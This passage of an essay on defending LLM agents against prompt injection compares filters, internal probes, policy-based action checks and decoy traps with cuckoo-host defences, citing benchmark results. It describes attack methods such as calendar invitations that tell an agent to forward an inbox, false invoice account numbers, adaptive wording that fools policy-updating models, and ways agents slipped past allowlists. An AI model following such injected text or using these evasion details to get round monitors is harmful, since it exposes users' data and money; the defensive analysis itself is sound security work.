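PIShield detects signs that an injection is present. It does best on attacks that fail, perhaps because an obvious injection is easy for both the probe and the model to detect. Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's instruction. Attackers should find this signal harder to fake, since an injection that doesn't shift the model's attention may have little effect. The cuckoo that parasitises leaf warblers faces a similar conflict if laying an egg the warblers would accept would harm its own reproduction.

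Even Attention Tracker's 95% on the successful Qwen attacks is a modest result. It corresponds to two equally wide bell curves about 2.3 standard deviations apart. With the base rate and losses from the earlier example, the best threshold would catch about 56% of such attacks. The successful and failed attacks may also have differed in wording or length, which could explain some of the gap.

A probe can also learn the wrong cue. Kale and Vishwanath found that seven numbers describing a conversation's length and current position were enough to rank attacks above harmless cases 91% to 98% of the time, which passes the usual test without any access to the model. When they removed the injection and kept the rest of the conversation the same, standard probes still raised an alarm in 80% of cases. The rate fell to 17% for new probes trained with such cases and with harmless text formatted like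 an injection.

These figures are for applications included in the probes' training data. In new applications, with a threshold carried over from training, the improved probes flagged 82% of the attacks that fooled the agent, while a simple text classifier trained on the same data flagged only 38%. But when the researchers set the threshold using harmless text from the new application, the text classifier flagged 87% and the probes 74%. An owner who can set the threshold on harmless text from the agent's own work may therefore gain little from looking inside the model.

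Neither test shows that internal signals still work against a determined attacker. Gupta and Tembey strengthened some attacks to make the models follow them more often, but the attacker never saw the signals' scores. Kale and Vishwanath did not test adaptive attacks, and they cite work in which attackers who know about a probe write text that makes the hidden states look harmless. So attackers can copy internal signals, though these are harder to copy than wording.

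### Harmful text with nothing to detect

Some harmful text contains no visible command. A false invoice might match a supplier's real one except for the bank account number, or a travel page might list the wrong departure time. The agent does what the user asked but relies on false information. This is crypsis, because the text contains nothing that a filter looking for instructions would detect.

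The little bronze-cuckoo of Australia lays dark eggs in its hosts' enclosed nests, where they are almost invisible. In *Cryptic cuckoo eggs hide from competing cuckoos*, Ros Gloag and colleagues (2014) put model eggs, painted dark or bright, in the nests of one host, the large-billed gerygone. The gerygones rarely rejected either kind, but other cuckoos, which often remove an egg before laying their own, were five times as likely to take a bright egg as a dark one. The dark colour therefore probably evolved to hide eggs from rival cuckoos rather than from hosts.

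Some ant parasites carry almost none of the compounds that ants use to recognise each other, so the ants have little odour to compare with their colony's.

In the threshold model, crypsis reduces the separation to zero. The curves for true and false invoices coincide, so a filter that rejects 5% of the true ones also catches 5% of the false ones, and moving the threshold changes both rates equally. More training examples would not help either, because the two invoices differ only in the digits of an account number, and those digits don't show whose account it is. That information is in the company's records or at the bank.

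Some evidence suggests that filters work less well when commands are less obvious. *Blind Spots in the Guard* (2026) found that detection fell sharply when injections were worded like the professional text around them. Gupta and Tembey cite a benchmark for web agents on which existing filters did much worse against attacks without explicit instructions. False facts are even harder to detect, because there may be no instruction to find.

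Internal signals are also unlikely to help, because the user wants the agent to pay attention to the account number on an invoice, and it will do so whether the number is true or false. A signature from the supplier could help by showing that the supplier wrote the number. Suppliers, unlike most people who publish web pages, have a reason to sign. These conclusions are inferences from how the defences work.

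Hosts sometimes respond to crypsis with simpler signatures, which make a parasite easier to notice. An owner could similarly require suppliers to submit invoices as a few fixed fields, such as an amount and an account number. This would leave little room for an injection written in ordinary sentences, but it would not stop an attacker from entering a false account number.

Avoiding commands also limits what an attacker can do. A false departure time might make a user miss a train, but it won't make the agent forward an inbox. A filter that forces attackers to rely on false facts therefore prevents some harm, even if it cannot detect those facts. This protection is weaker for an agent that pays bills, because a false account number may be all a thief needs.

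## Adding defences behind the filter

A false invoice can pass a filter if nothing in its text looks suspicious. The fraud can still fail if a second check, between the agent and the bank, allows payments only to accounts the company already uses. Many hosts likewise have more than one chance to stop a parasite. Biologists use the term "defence portfolio" for several lines of defence that work one after another against the same enemy.

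### Lines of defence in the nest

A host can drive off the adult cuckoo, reject its egg, reject its chick, or stop feeding the young bird once it has left the nest. *Advances in the Study of Coevolution Between Avian Brood Parasites and Their Hosts* (Feeney, Welbergen and Langmore, 2014) describes signs of an arms race at every stage, but many hosts defend themselves well at one stage and have no defence at another.

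The superb fairy-wren, a small Australian bird, accepts cuckoo eggs but abandons about 40% of cuckoo chicks. Gerygones also usually accept the egg, but they throw the cuckoo chick out within hours of hatching. By the time fairy-wrens abandon a nest, the cuckoo has destroyed their brood, so leaving only spares them weeks of feeding the cuckoo and lets them breed again. Gerygones can save at least some of their own young if they act before the cuckoo chick pushes out its nestmates.

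The fairy-wren's main cue is that the chick is alone in the nest. Cuckoo chicks always are, because they push out everything else. Feeney and colleagues call this kind of defence "recognition-free", since the bird need not know what a cuckoo chick looks like. It also avoids misimprinting, which could make a host reject its own chicks from then on. But fairy-wrens sometimes have a single chick of their own, which they might reject by mistake. They reduce these mistakes by also using the chick's appearance and calls, and by responding to how high the risk of cuckoos seems.

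One defence can make another easier to evolve, which biologists call strategy-facilitation. For example, a host that already recognises adult cuckoos may more easily evolve the ability to recognise their eggs or chicks. A defence can also remove the selection pressure that maintains another, which is called strategy-blocking. If a host throws out nearly every cuckoo egg, few cuckoo chicks hatch, and rejecting chicks is hardly worth the risk of rejecting its own.

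Feeney and colleagues consider both ideas plausible but hard to demonstrate, because a host may lack a defence for other reasons, such as a nest too dark for it to see the eggs well or a parasite that arrived recently. Blocking doesn't explain the fairy-wren very well, since a defence that misses 60% of cuckoo chicks should leave plenty of selection pressure to reject eggs too. The fairy-wren's dim, domed nest may be the better explanation.

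The evidence for blocking is clearer in the eggs themselves. *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes* compared African warblers and weavers and found, as blocking predicts, that hosts tend to have either eggs that match closely within a clutch or eggs that differ from other females'. The tawny-flanked prinia in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* also fits this prediction, with varied eggs and crude discrimination.

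### Limiting the damage

Biologists call defences that reduce the number of successful parasites, such as rejecting eggs and chicks, resistance, and defences that reduce the damage each successful parasite does, tolerance. Great spotted cuckoos usually break some of a magpie's eggs when they lay, and their chicks grow up alongside the magpie's, so a magpie with a larger clutch has more young left. Some hosts of the brown-headed cowbird, those with a longer history of parasitism, instead lay smaller clutches and nest more often, so they have less to lose in each nest.

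Expósito-Granados, Parejo and colleagues (2017), in *An experimental test of host's life history traits modulation*, found only one earlier study that directly tested the value of tolerance in cuckoo hosts. That study compared how many young magpies survived as the number of cuckoo eggs in a nest rose, and showed greater tolerance in heavily parasitised populations.

Their own experiment tested whether magpies become more tolerant when the risk rises. They played cuckoo calls near 23 nests, played the calls of a harmless bird near 14 and left 17 quiet. Magpies that heard cuckoos did not lay more eggs or reject more model eggs. In this population, parasitised nests rarely produce young magpies, so larger clutches may not help much.

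An agent's owner can build a similar portfolio. The matches in the table are inferences from the birds.

| Host's defence | Agent's defence | What it can still save |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting the egg | Screening text before the agent reads it | Everything, if it catches the injection |
| Throwing out the chick | Checking each action before it happens | Everything except the interrupted task |
| Laying small clutches more often | Limiting what the agent can reach in each task | Whatever that task did not need |
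| Laying extra eggs | Making actions reversible, with backups or delayed payments | Whatever the owner can restore in time |

Limited permissions and reversible actions both lower *E*, the harm from an exploitation. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a design for healthcare based on the assumption that an agent will sometimes follow an injection. A separate program holds the real passwords, network rules restrict where the agent can send data, and a sandbox contains any code it runs. The design also labels untrusted text for the model, but the paper treats labelling as the weakest layer because it works only if the model follows instructions about how to read the text.

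Layered defences can limit the damage from attacks they don't stop. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences that rely on the model to protect secrets. Each defence alone allowed a leak with a severity of at least 0.9. Combined, they still allowed leaks, but the highest severity in 5,000 attacks was 0.10. A filter on the model's output, which did not rely on the model, prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks.

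Tolerance doesn't necessarily harm the parasite, so it may weaken selection for better mimicry. Restoring deleted files from a backup could similarly give an attacker less reason to improve, since it repairs the damage without revealing anything to the attacker. Cancelling a fraudulent payment is different because it also takes away the attacker's income, which could make the attack unprofitable.

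### Blocking an action without recognising the injection

A system-level defence is a rule outside the model that limits what the agent may do, whether or not anything recognises the injection. *Progent* (2025) describes one such defence, also called Progent. Suppose a user asks an agent protected by it to summarise Thursday's appointments.

1. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy before the agent reads any outside text. In this case, the policy allows only the tool that reads the calendar.
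2. The agent reads the calendar. One invitation contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox, and the agent is completely fooled.
3. The agent proposes a call to the email tool, with the attacker's address as the recipient.
4. An ordinary program compares the tool's name and the details of the call with the policy. The policy does not allow the email tool, so the program blocks the call.
5. The agent can still finish the summary.

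The program that blocks the email never reads the invitation, so better wording would not have helped the attacker. Like the fairy-wren, it relies on a simple fact about the situation and does not need to recognise the enemy. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to the reference monitor, a 1970s design in which a small, tamperproof program checks every access to a computer's resources.

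Sometimes the right policy depends on what the agent reads, for instance when a user asks it to do everything on a to-do list. Progent therefore uses a language model to decide whether to update the policy after a tool returns its output. A malicious output could cause that model to loosen the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out this risk, and adds that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand and that Progent checks only tool calls. Progent would therefore not stop an injection that makes the agent put a false statement in its summary.

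Some systems also check where the details of a tool call came from. In CaMeL, one model writes a program from the user's request alone, while a second model reads outside text but can't call tools. ROPE blocks sensitive calls when a value such as an account number comes from untrusted text rather than the user. This would stop a payment to the account on a false invoice. But a genuine invoice also supplies an account number, so the user would presumably have to confirm the number or the owner would have to approve the supplier in advance.

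### Tests of system-level defences

Progent's designers reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a much weaker agent, running on the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, and added an attack designed to fool the model that updates the policy. This attack described the malicious action as a routine step the user had already approved. The table gives averages over three runs.

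| Application | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent and standard attack | Attack success, Progent and adaptive attack | Tasks completed under standard attack, no defence | Tasks completed under standard attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack (messaging) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace (office) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
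| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one, perhaps because its gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey. The office tasks don't test Progent's security, because no attack succeeded on them even without a defence. Excluding those tasks, the average attack success rate is 38.7% with no defence, 6.4% with Progent and 4.0% with Progent under the adaptive attack.

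In banking, Progent stopped most attacks without reducing the number of tasks completed. In Slack, the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks, so attacks may have failed partly because the agent was doing less overall. Progent also required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

Narisetty and colleagues tested eight user tasks per application and one handwritten adaptive attack. They did not try an attack that uses only actions the policy already allows, which may be an attacker's most promising approach. They also work for a company that builds similar defences.

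The AutoDojo tests by Ma and colleagues used a stronger adaptive attacker. The table shows their results for agents running GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed without attacks | AgentDojo static attack success | AgentDojo adaptive attack success | AgentDyn tasks completed without attacks | AgentDyn adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 46.7% | 59.1% |
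| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 12.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 18.3% | 7.7% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested | not tested |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 43.3% | 2.9% |

On AgentDojo, adaptive attacks succeeded more often than the static attack against DRIFT, a system-level defence that also uses a model to judge instructions, as they had against the three filters. They did not succeed more often against Progent, CaMeL or ROPE. However, DRIFT allowed slightly fewer adaptive attacks than Progent did, so a defence whose score holds steady under adaptive attack can still protect less well than one whose score gets worse.

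The reported success rates of adaptive attacks against Progent and DRIFT are probably too low because, to save money, Ma and colleagues developed the attacks against versions that used one helper model and tested them against versions that used another. Adaptive attacks also did slightly better than static ones against Progent on three of the other four models tested. ROPE's results need independent confirmation because several of these researchers also designed it.

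These defences vary widely in how much they reduce an agent's usefulness. Progent lowered the share of tasks completed by only a few points on AgentDojo, but on the more open-ended AgentDyn it cut that share from 46.7% to 6.7%. CaMeL more than halved task completion on AgentDojo, and Ma and colleagues did not run it on AgentDyn because it would have needed extensive new policies for each application.

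Much of this loss comes from requests that let the agent choose what to do. Ma and colleagues found that for many such requests, Progent and DRIFT allow only tools that read information. If the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, this restriction stops an injection from sending money, but it also stops the agent from doing most of the list. Loosening the policy so the agent can work would also let attackers do more.

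Progent's protection on these requests was also uneven. With GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 2 of 24 cases, compared with 13 of 24 for PIGuard. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, successful attacks on Progent rose from 1 to 5. These are few cases, but a system-level defence seems to work best when the user states the action. An owner could encourage this by offering separate commands for reading a list and acting on it.

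### Traps for a hijacked agent

An action check can also look for behaviour that no legitimate task would require. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) puts three kinds of trap among an agent's tools. Decoy tools have names that suggest stealing data, but calling one only raises an alarm. Fake passwords raise an alarm if the agent tries to send them anywhere. An allowlist raises an alarm if a payment, email or link goes to a destination the owner has not approved.

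Rassul and Rashid then wrote 48 attacks to avoid the traps, some with full knowledge of how the traps worked. They planned 1,728 runs across four models, 858 of them on the two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. They reported that AgentShield caught every successful attack on those two models, but there were only 43, all on GPT-4o-mini. With so few successes, AgentShield's true miss rate for successful attacks could still be as high as about 7%.

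On the two open models, 41 attacks succeeded and 7 escaped detection. Llama 3.3 sometimes put spaces in an account number, so it no longer matched the number the allowlist checked. DeepSeek-V3 put stolen credentials into a password-change field the allowlist did not cover.

The decoy tools can have caught at most 15 of the 43 successful attacks, because GPT-4o-mini called them 15 times in the adaptive runs. In an earlier test on the same model, the allowlist raised 120 alarms and the decoys raised 15. But GPT-5-mini called decoys 52 times in runs where no attack reached its goal, so a decoy can reveal a hijacked agent before the agent does any damage.

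The paper is also inconsistent about how often attacks succeed. It reports that AgentShield caught all 125 successful attacks on GPT-5-mini in the main test, but a later comparison lists that model's attack success rate as zero. The two tests may define success differently, which makes the detection rates harder to interpret.

AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 harmless runs, but these were 97 tasks repeated five times on one model. The allowlist would flag a real user's first payment to a new supplier, so its false rejection rate depends on how often users deal with someone new. An attacker who uses approved tools and an approved recipient would avoid all three traps.

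### When layers fail together

Suppose a filter and an action check each miss 10% of injections. If their failures are independent, only 1% get past both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that miss rates can be multiplied in this way only if the layers really do fail independently. If each layer misses a share *m*, the share that gets past both is

*m*² + *φ m*(1 − *m*),

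where *φ* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both layers miss exactly the same injections.

| Correlation (*φ*) | Injections that get past both layers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.30 | 3.7% |
| 0.75 | 7.8% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

The middle rows use the range of correlations from an experiment cited in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026). The experiment tested seven layers of defence against jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its own rules. The correlation was positive for all 15 pairs of layers that the researchers could measure. In the example, defences with correlations in this range let through roughly four to eight times as many injections as they would if they were independent. However, all seven layers worked on the prompt or on the model's response to it, so a filter and an action check might be less correlated.

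Nearly all of the correlations disappeared when the researchers compared attacks of similar difficulty. Suppose, for example, that 90% of injections are crude and 10% are subtle, and each layer misses 2% of the crude ones and 82% of the subtle ones. Each layer then misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, 6.8% of all injections get past both, because the subtle ones are hard for both. An attacker who adapts will send only subtle injections, and 67% of those will get through.

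A second layer is therefore most useful if it misses different injections than the filter does. Another language model may miss many of the same ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a comparison in which programs written by twelve models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent.

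A check on the agent's actions is more likely to have different weaknesses from the filter because it uses different evidence. In tests by Rassul and Rashid, ProtectAI flagged 97.5% of harmless Kurdish prompts, and Prompt Guard 2 caught only about 1% of attacks in any language tested. AgentShield's traps do not read the text, so neither weakness directly applies to them. Progent is less independent of the filter than it looks. The model that updates its policy reads the same tool outputs as the filter, so an injection that looks like ordinary data might fool both.

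More layers also produce more false alarms. If two layers each stop 5% of harmless tasks, together they stop between 5% and 10%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Layers can also interfere with each other. *DefenseComposer* (2026) examined 38 harmless tasks that failed behind four defences and attributed 30 of the failures to interactions between the defences. For example, one defence might rewrite a text and cause the next to refuse it. In another combination, keeping a record of where each text came from raised the share of harmless tasks completed from 5% to 35%, with no successful attacks before or after. An owner therefore has to test the layers together, because separate tests would miss failures caused by interactions.

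### Whether a second layer weakens the filter

Strategy-blocking suggests that a good action check will make the filter less valuable, and the threshold rule supports this. In the earlier worked example, a filter with a separation of 3 does best when it catches 77% of injections. Suppose an action check stops 95% of the injections that pass the filter. *E* then falls from 100*R* to 5*R*, and the filter does best when it catches only 40% of injections. In return, it rejects about one harmless text in 1,800, instead of one in 86.

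| Filter setting | Loss per 1,000 texts while the action check works | Loss per 1,000 texts if the action check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Original threshold, catches 77% | 13*R* | 35*R* |
| Looser threshold, catches 40% | 4*R* | 61*R* |

These figures leave out the action check's own false alarms, which are the same in both rows. Loosening the filter is the better choice unless the action check fails more than about a quarter of the time, so an owner who loosens it is not necessarily careless. But the benefit lasts only while the action check keeps working, and its failure may go unnoticed if nobody tests it after attackers adapt.

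Nobody seems to have measured whether companies neglect their filters after adding a system-level defence. The closest evidence comes from research on people who supervise machines. In a 1993 laboratory study, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found that people noticed fewer failures in an automated system when it was consistently reliable than when its reliability varied. Narisetty and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, in which users who must approve many actions stop checking them carefully. This work makes neglect plausible, but it doesn't address the threshold of an injection filter.

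Feeney and colleagues note that many hosts that parasites no longer use still reject foreign eggs, so a defence can outlast the need for it. An owner can similarly keep the filter scoring every text after loosening its threshold. Reviewers can then keep measuring the filter's error rates, and the owner can tighten the threshold at once if the action check fails.

An action check can also strengthen other defences, as strategy-facilitation predicts. Rassul and Rashid used the alarms from their decoy tools to train a classifier that recognises hijacked agents by their pattern of tool calls. It caught 99.1% of the hijacks in a separate test set, with no false alarms in 525 harmless samples, and did almost as well on models left out of its training data. Similarly, when an action check blocks a suspicious payment, a reviewer can find the injection in what the agent had read and add it to the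 filter's training data. Neither method provides training examples of injections that avoid every alarm.

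## Judging whether the defender is still winning

A defender can miss most attacks and still do well. Reed warblers accept 81% of real cuckoo eggs, but at the British parasitism rate of 6%, even a pair that never rejected an egg would keep an average of 94% of its clutch. A filter that rejects every text, on the other hand, stops every injection but leaves the agent with nothing to read. So the share of injections caught can't show whether a defender is winning.

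### What winning means

A better definition is that the defender is winning if the agent is worth more than the combined losses from attacks and from the defence itself, and if attackers cannot easily restore their success. Losses from the defence include false rejections, the resources used for screening and retraining, and the time people spend reviewing alarms.

Suppose an agent reads 100,000 texts a month and would be worth 8,000*R* a month if nobody attacked it. As in the earlier example, one text in a thousand carries an injection, *E* is 100*R* and the filter starts with a separation of 3. Running and retraining the filter costs 1,500*R* a month.

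| Situation | Losses to attacks and false rejections | Cost of running the filter | What the agent is still worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10,000*R* | none | −2,000*R* |
| Filter, before attackers respond | 3,500*R* | 1,500*R* | 3,000*R* |
| Filter, after one round of copying | 8,400*R* | 1,500*R* | −1,900*R* |
| Filter retrained three days after each monthly disguise | 4,000*R* | 1,500*R* | 2,500*R* |

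Without a filter, the agent runs at a loss, and the owner would do better to switch it off. The filter makes the agent worth running until attackers copy the injections that got through. After that, the filter still saves slightly more than it costs, but the agent runs at a loss again. An owner who checked the accounts before the attackers responded would have thought the defender had won.

Attackers can restore their success cheaply if a new disguise earns them more than they spend finding it. Fast retraining makes this harder, because a disguise that works for three days reaches a tenth as many texts as one that works for thirty. Nobody seems to have applied this definition to a working agent. The definition also covers only the owner unless *E* includes the harm to people whose data the agent could leak.

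### Four long-run outcomes

Kilner and Langmore find four long-run outcomes in both birds and social insects: successful resistance, a defence portfolio, acceptance and tolerance.

A host that successfully resists its parasite drives it to another host or to extinction. The chaffinch may have done this. *Outcomes of Brood Parasite–Host Interactions Mediated by Egg Matching* (Vikan, Fossøy and colleagues, 2011) reports that chaffinches in a part of Norway where cuckoos do not parasitise them rejected other species' eggs in 42 of 47 trials. Museums hold cuckoo eggs that resemble finch eggs, ten of them from chaffinch nests, so cuckoos probably once specialised in chaffinches. Chaffinch eggs also cluster around two colours more than eggs of the closely related brambling do. Selection would produce this pattern if cuckoos had copied the colours in between.

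Cuckoos still parasitise bramblings in northern Finland, although bramblings recognise foreign eggs well too. The difference may be that bramblings tend to change breeding sites from year to year. Researchers in Lapland marked 1,945 breeding adults and later caught only 11 of them at the same site, whereas 39% of marked chaffinches nested at the same site the next year. Bramblings from places without cuckoos probably keep diluting any change in egg colour that evolves where cuckoos are common. A filter trained on pooled data from thousands of agents might similarly respond too weakly to an attack on a few of them, though this is an inference.

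A host with a defence portfolio may let a parasite past one line of defence and stop it at the next, so we can't judge who is winning from one line alone. A host that practises acceptance raises whatever it finds in the nest, as dunnocks do. Parasites also succeed against a tolerant host, but each success harms the host less. Any of these outcomes can count as winning for an agent's defender if the agent remains worth running. For example, an owner whose agent only writes summaries for its user might reasonably let every injection through.

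A filter's alarms may stop because attackers have given up or because every injection now gets past it. The owner can tell which by planting test injections and by having someone read a random sample of accepted texts.

None of these outcomes has to be permanent. Feeney and colleagues cite the biologist Manuel Soler, who suggests that continuing contests may be only unstable stages before the parasite switches hosts or one side dies out. Egg mimicry can change in as little as 40 years, according to *From micro- to macroevolution* by Medina, Kilner and Langmore, but some strains of the common cuckoo have used their hosts for 65,000 to 80,000 years. Biologists therefore usually see only one moment in a long contest, while a filter's owner can watch many rounds in a year.

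### Why hosts accept obvious parasites

Many hosts accept eggs that look nothing like their own, and biologists disagree about why. One explanation is evolutionary lag, meaning that these hosts would do better to reject the eggs but have not had time to evolve the defence. The other is equilibrium, meaning that rejecting them would not leave the hosts better off.

The best evidence for lag comes from the brown-headed cowbird, which spread across North America over the past two centuries as people cleared forests. Davies describes how Hosoi and Rothstein compared grassland and scrub birds, which have long lived with cowbirds, with forest birds, which met them recently. The long-standing hosts reject more eggs, even after allowing for how many young each species loses to a cowbird chick. Among these hosts, species that lose more young also reject more eggs, but among the forest birds rejection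 is unrelated to losses, as expected if their defenses lag.

The case for equilibrium depends on how much rejection can harm the host. Reed warblers gain from rejecting eggs that closely match their own only where parasitism is common. Some cowbird hosts have bills too small to remove the thick-shelled egg, so they must keep it or abandon the nest, and keeping it may be better if other nest sites are scarce. In Australia, splendid fairy-wrens that raise a cuckoo still have time to breed again, and can end the season with as many young as pairs that escaped parasitism. This makes a cuckoo less harmful, but it doesn't explain why the birds don't avoid the work of raising it.

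In models by Takasu and colleagues, rejection can also reduce its own value. As rejection spreads, the parasites decline until parasitism is too rare for rejection to do hosts more good than harm. The population can then settle into a stable mixture of hosts that reject and hosts that accept.

In Davies's count, 27 of 51 cowbird hosts rejected fewer than a quarter of poorly matched eggs, compared with 15 of 58 cuckoo hosts. Both lag and equilibrium could explain this difference. Cowbirds have more new hosts, which may not have had time to evolve rejection. Takasu's work also predicts that once the worst-affected hosts reject cowbird eggs, cowbirds decline and the remaining hosts do better to accept them. Davies concludes that nature probably contains a mixture of lag and equilibrium.

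The same uncertainty arises over a filter that lets most injections through, because a threshold that was once the best choice may now lag behind a change in how common injections are. In the worked example, the best threshold at a separation of 2 catches only 44% of injections. If injections become ten times as common, a much stricter threshold is best, and it catches 84%. An owner who keeps the old threshold then loses about 575*R* per thousand texts, compared with 316*R* at the new one.

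The cowbird comparison suggests a test for an owner with many agents, though nobody seems to have tried it. Thresholds chosen with care should be stricter for agents that face more attacks or could do more harm. If every agent uses the supplier's default regardless of its work, the owner has probably never calculated what the thresholds should be.

Recording the reason for each threshold also helps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that the model's greater hacking ability led the company to choose a wider safety margin for its classifiers, so they will block some harmless requests. These classifiers guard against misuse by users, not injection, but the explanation follows the threshold rule, since the company accepts more false rejections because a mistake could now do more harm. An owner who records *p*, *E* and *R* can later see which of them has changed.

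### Defences after the attacks stop

When attacks become rare, an owner may want to retire the filter or stop maintaining it. Evidence from chaffinches suggests that the ability to recognise attacks can outlast the attacks themselves, but evidence from the village weaver, an African bird, shows that other parts of a defence may not last.

People took village weavers to Hispaniola more than 200 years ago and to Mauritius in 1886. Neither island has a cuckoo that mimics weaver eggs. On both islands, eggs within a clutch became more varied, while different females' eggs became more alike. For *Persistence of Egg Recognition in the Absence of Cuckoo Brood Parasitism* (2006), David Lahti put foreign eggs in nests on the islands and in Africa. When a local egg was spotted and the host's were plain, or the reverse, weavers rejected it 55% of the time in The Gambia and 15% of the time on Hispaniola.

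After more than 100 generations without the cuckoo, the weavers on Hispaniola could still recognise foreign eggs, but their own eggs had lost much of the distinctiveness that made this ability useful. The birds seemed to have lost the ability because eggs on the island had become more alike, so foreign eggs differed less from the host's own. To account for this, Lahti painted some eggs in colours that are common in Africa but rare or absent on Hispaniola, and compared birds that faced equally different eggs. Lahti found no remaining difference in rejection between the island and African populations.

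Lahti suggests that recognition may be little burden to a bird that doesn't need to use it, whereas a female pigments every egg she lays. Recognition may also depend on brain functions that serve other purposes. *Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes* reports a similar result for the leiothrix, an Asian cuckoo host that people introduced to Hawaii between 1911 and 1937.

But a retained defence may still have a use. Some birds lay eggs in the nests of their own species, and *Host responses to interspecific brood parasitism* considers whether this explains why thrushes reject foreign eggs. *Egg rejection in blackbirds Turdus merula* argues for past parasitism by cuckoos instead, because thrushes also attack model cuckoos. Lahti thinks parasitism within the species is unlikely to explain the retained defence in weavers, because it should have preserved their distinctive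 eggs as well.

A stored filter stays the same while the text around it changes. Trusted text stays distinctive only if staff use fixed invoice fields, label sources and sign instructions every day. If filters follow the weavers' pattern, these habits will lapse before the filter loses its ability to recognise injections.

Suppose a filter with a separation of 3 catches 77% of injections and rejects 1.2% of harmless text. The owner's harmless text then becomes more varied, and its scores spread 50% more widely. The same threshold now rejects 6.5% of harmless text. If the owner raises the threshold to bring false rejections back to 1.2%, the catch rate falls to 34%. The filter has not changed, and a test on old saved text would show no problem.

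An owner who retires a filter should therefore keep the labels, marks and fixed formats, because rebuilding them takes longer than switching a filter back on. Attacks may also be rare because the filter deters them, which the owner could test by switching it off for a few agents that can do little harm and checking whether injections increase. All of this advice is inferred from the birds.

### What to measure

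The most useful single figure is the attack success rate in repeated adaptive tests. The owner runs an attacking program against every new version of the filter or the agent, with the same budget, starting injections and user tasks each time. The model inside an agent can change quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November.

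The owner should also record how many attempts each success takes. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface with extended thinking. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%. Some targets therefore seem to fail almost at once while others withstand 200 attempts, a difference that an average would hide. Multiplying the number of attempts by the cost of each gives an estimate of what an attacker must spend.

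Another measure is the time from the release of an updated filter until attackers regain a level of success chosen in advance. In the earlier example, suppose retraining takes five days. If new disguises appear every ten days instead of every month, the average loss per thousand texts rises from 43*R* to 60*R*, even though each update works just as well on the day of its release.

The owner also needs the false rejection rate on current text and the number of harmless tasks the defence stops. Without them, a stricter filter can look like a better one, as may have happened with the learning scanner that Kaiser and Dhar tested.

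### What laboratories report

Results from different releases are comparable only if the tests match, and the weavers on Hispaniola show how easily a changed test can mislead. Researchers there found between 1974 and 1982 that the birds rejected 15% of eggs that differed from their own. A study published in 1999 put the figure at 68% and concluded that the weavers had quickly regained their defence after another parasite, the shiny cowbird, arrived. *Egg rejection behavior in a population exposed to parasitism* (2008) dates that arrival to the 1970s.

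Lahti approximated both methods using eggs tested in a single season, and got 15% with the older method and 64% with the newer one. The older method counted eggs as different if only one had spots, while the newer one also required a difference in colour. The apparent recovery may therefore have come entirely from the change in method.

Anthropic's results allow a few matched comparisons. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, covers a benchmark of 19 scenarios run by the security firm Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute. A single attack attempt succeeded about 18% of the time against Opus 4.6, about 14% against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.1% against Mythos Preview. A companion entry, *Gray Swan*, explains that Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected errors in the benchmark's grading, so earlier scores may not be comparable with these.

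In a June 2026 coding test, an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts at each scenario succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8 (Digital Applied, 2026). But newer models have not improved on every test. Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. On coding and computer-use safety, however, Anthropic reports that it did better than Opus 4.8 but worse than the earlier Mythos Preview.

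Other comparisons are less reliable. The February card and the Opus 4.8 card may have used different attacks, so the fact that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment does not necessarily mean that Opus 4.8 is less resistant. Anthropic also says that Sonnet 5 resists injections better than Sonnet 4.6, but it measured this partly with a new benchmark.

According to OpenAI's October figure, its model GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, which implies that about one in 35 succeeded (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). This figure cannot be used to rank GPT-6 Sol against Claude models, because they were given different tests.

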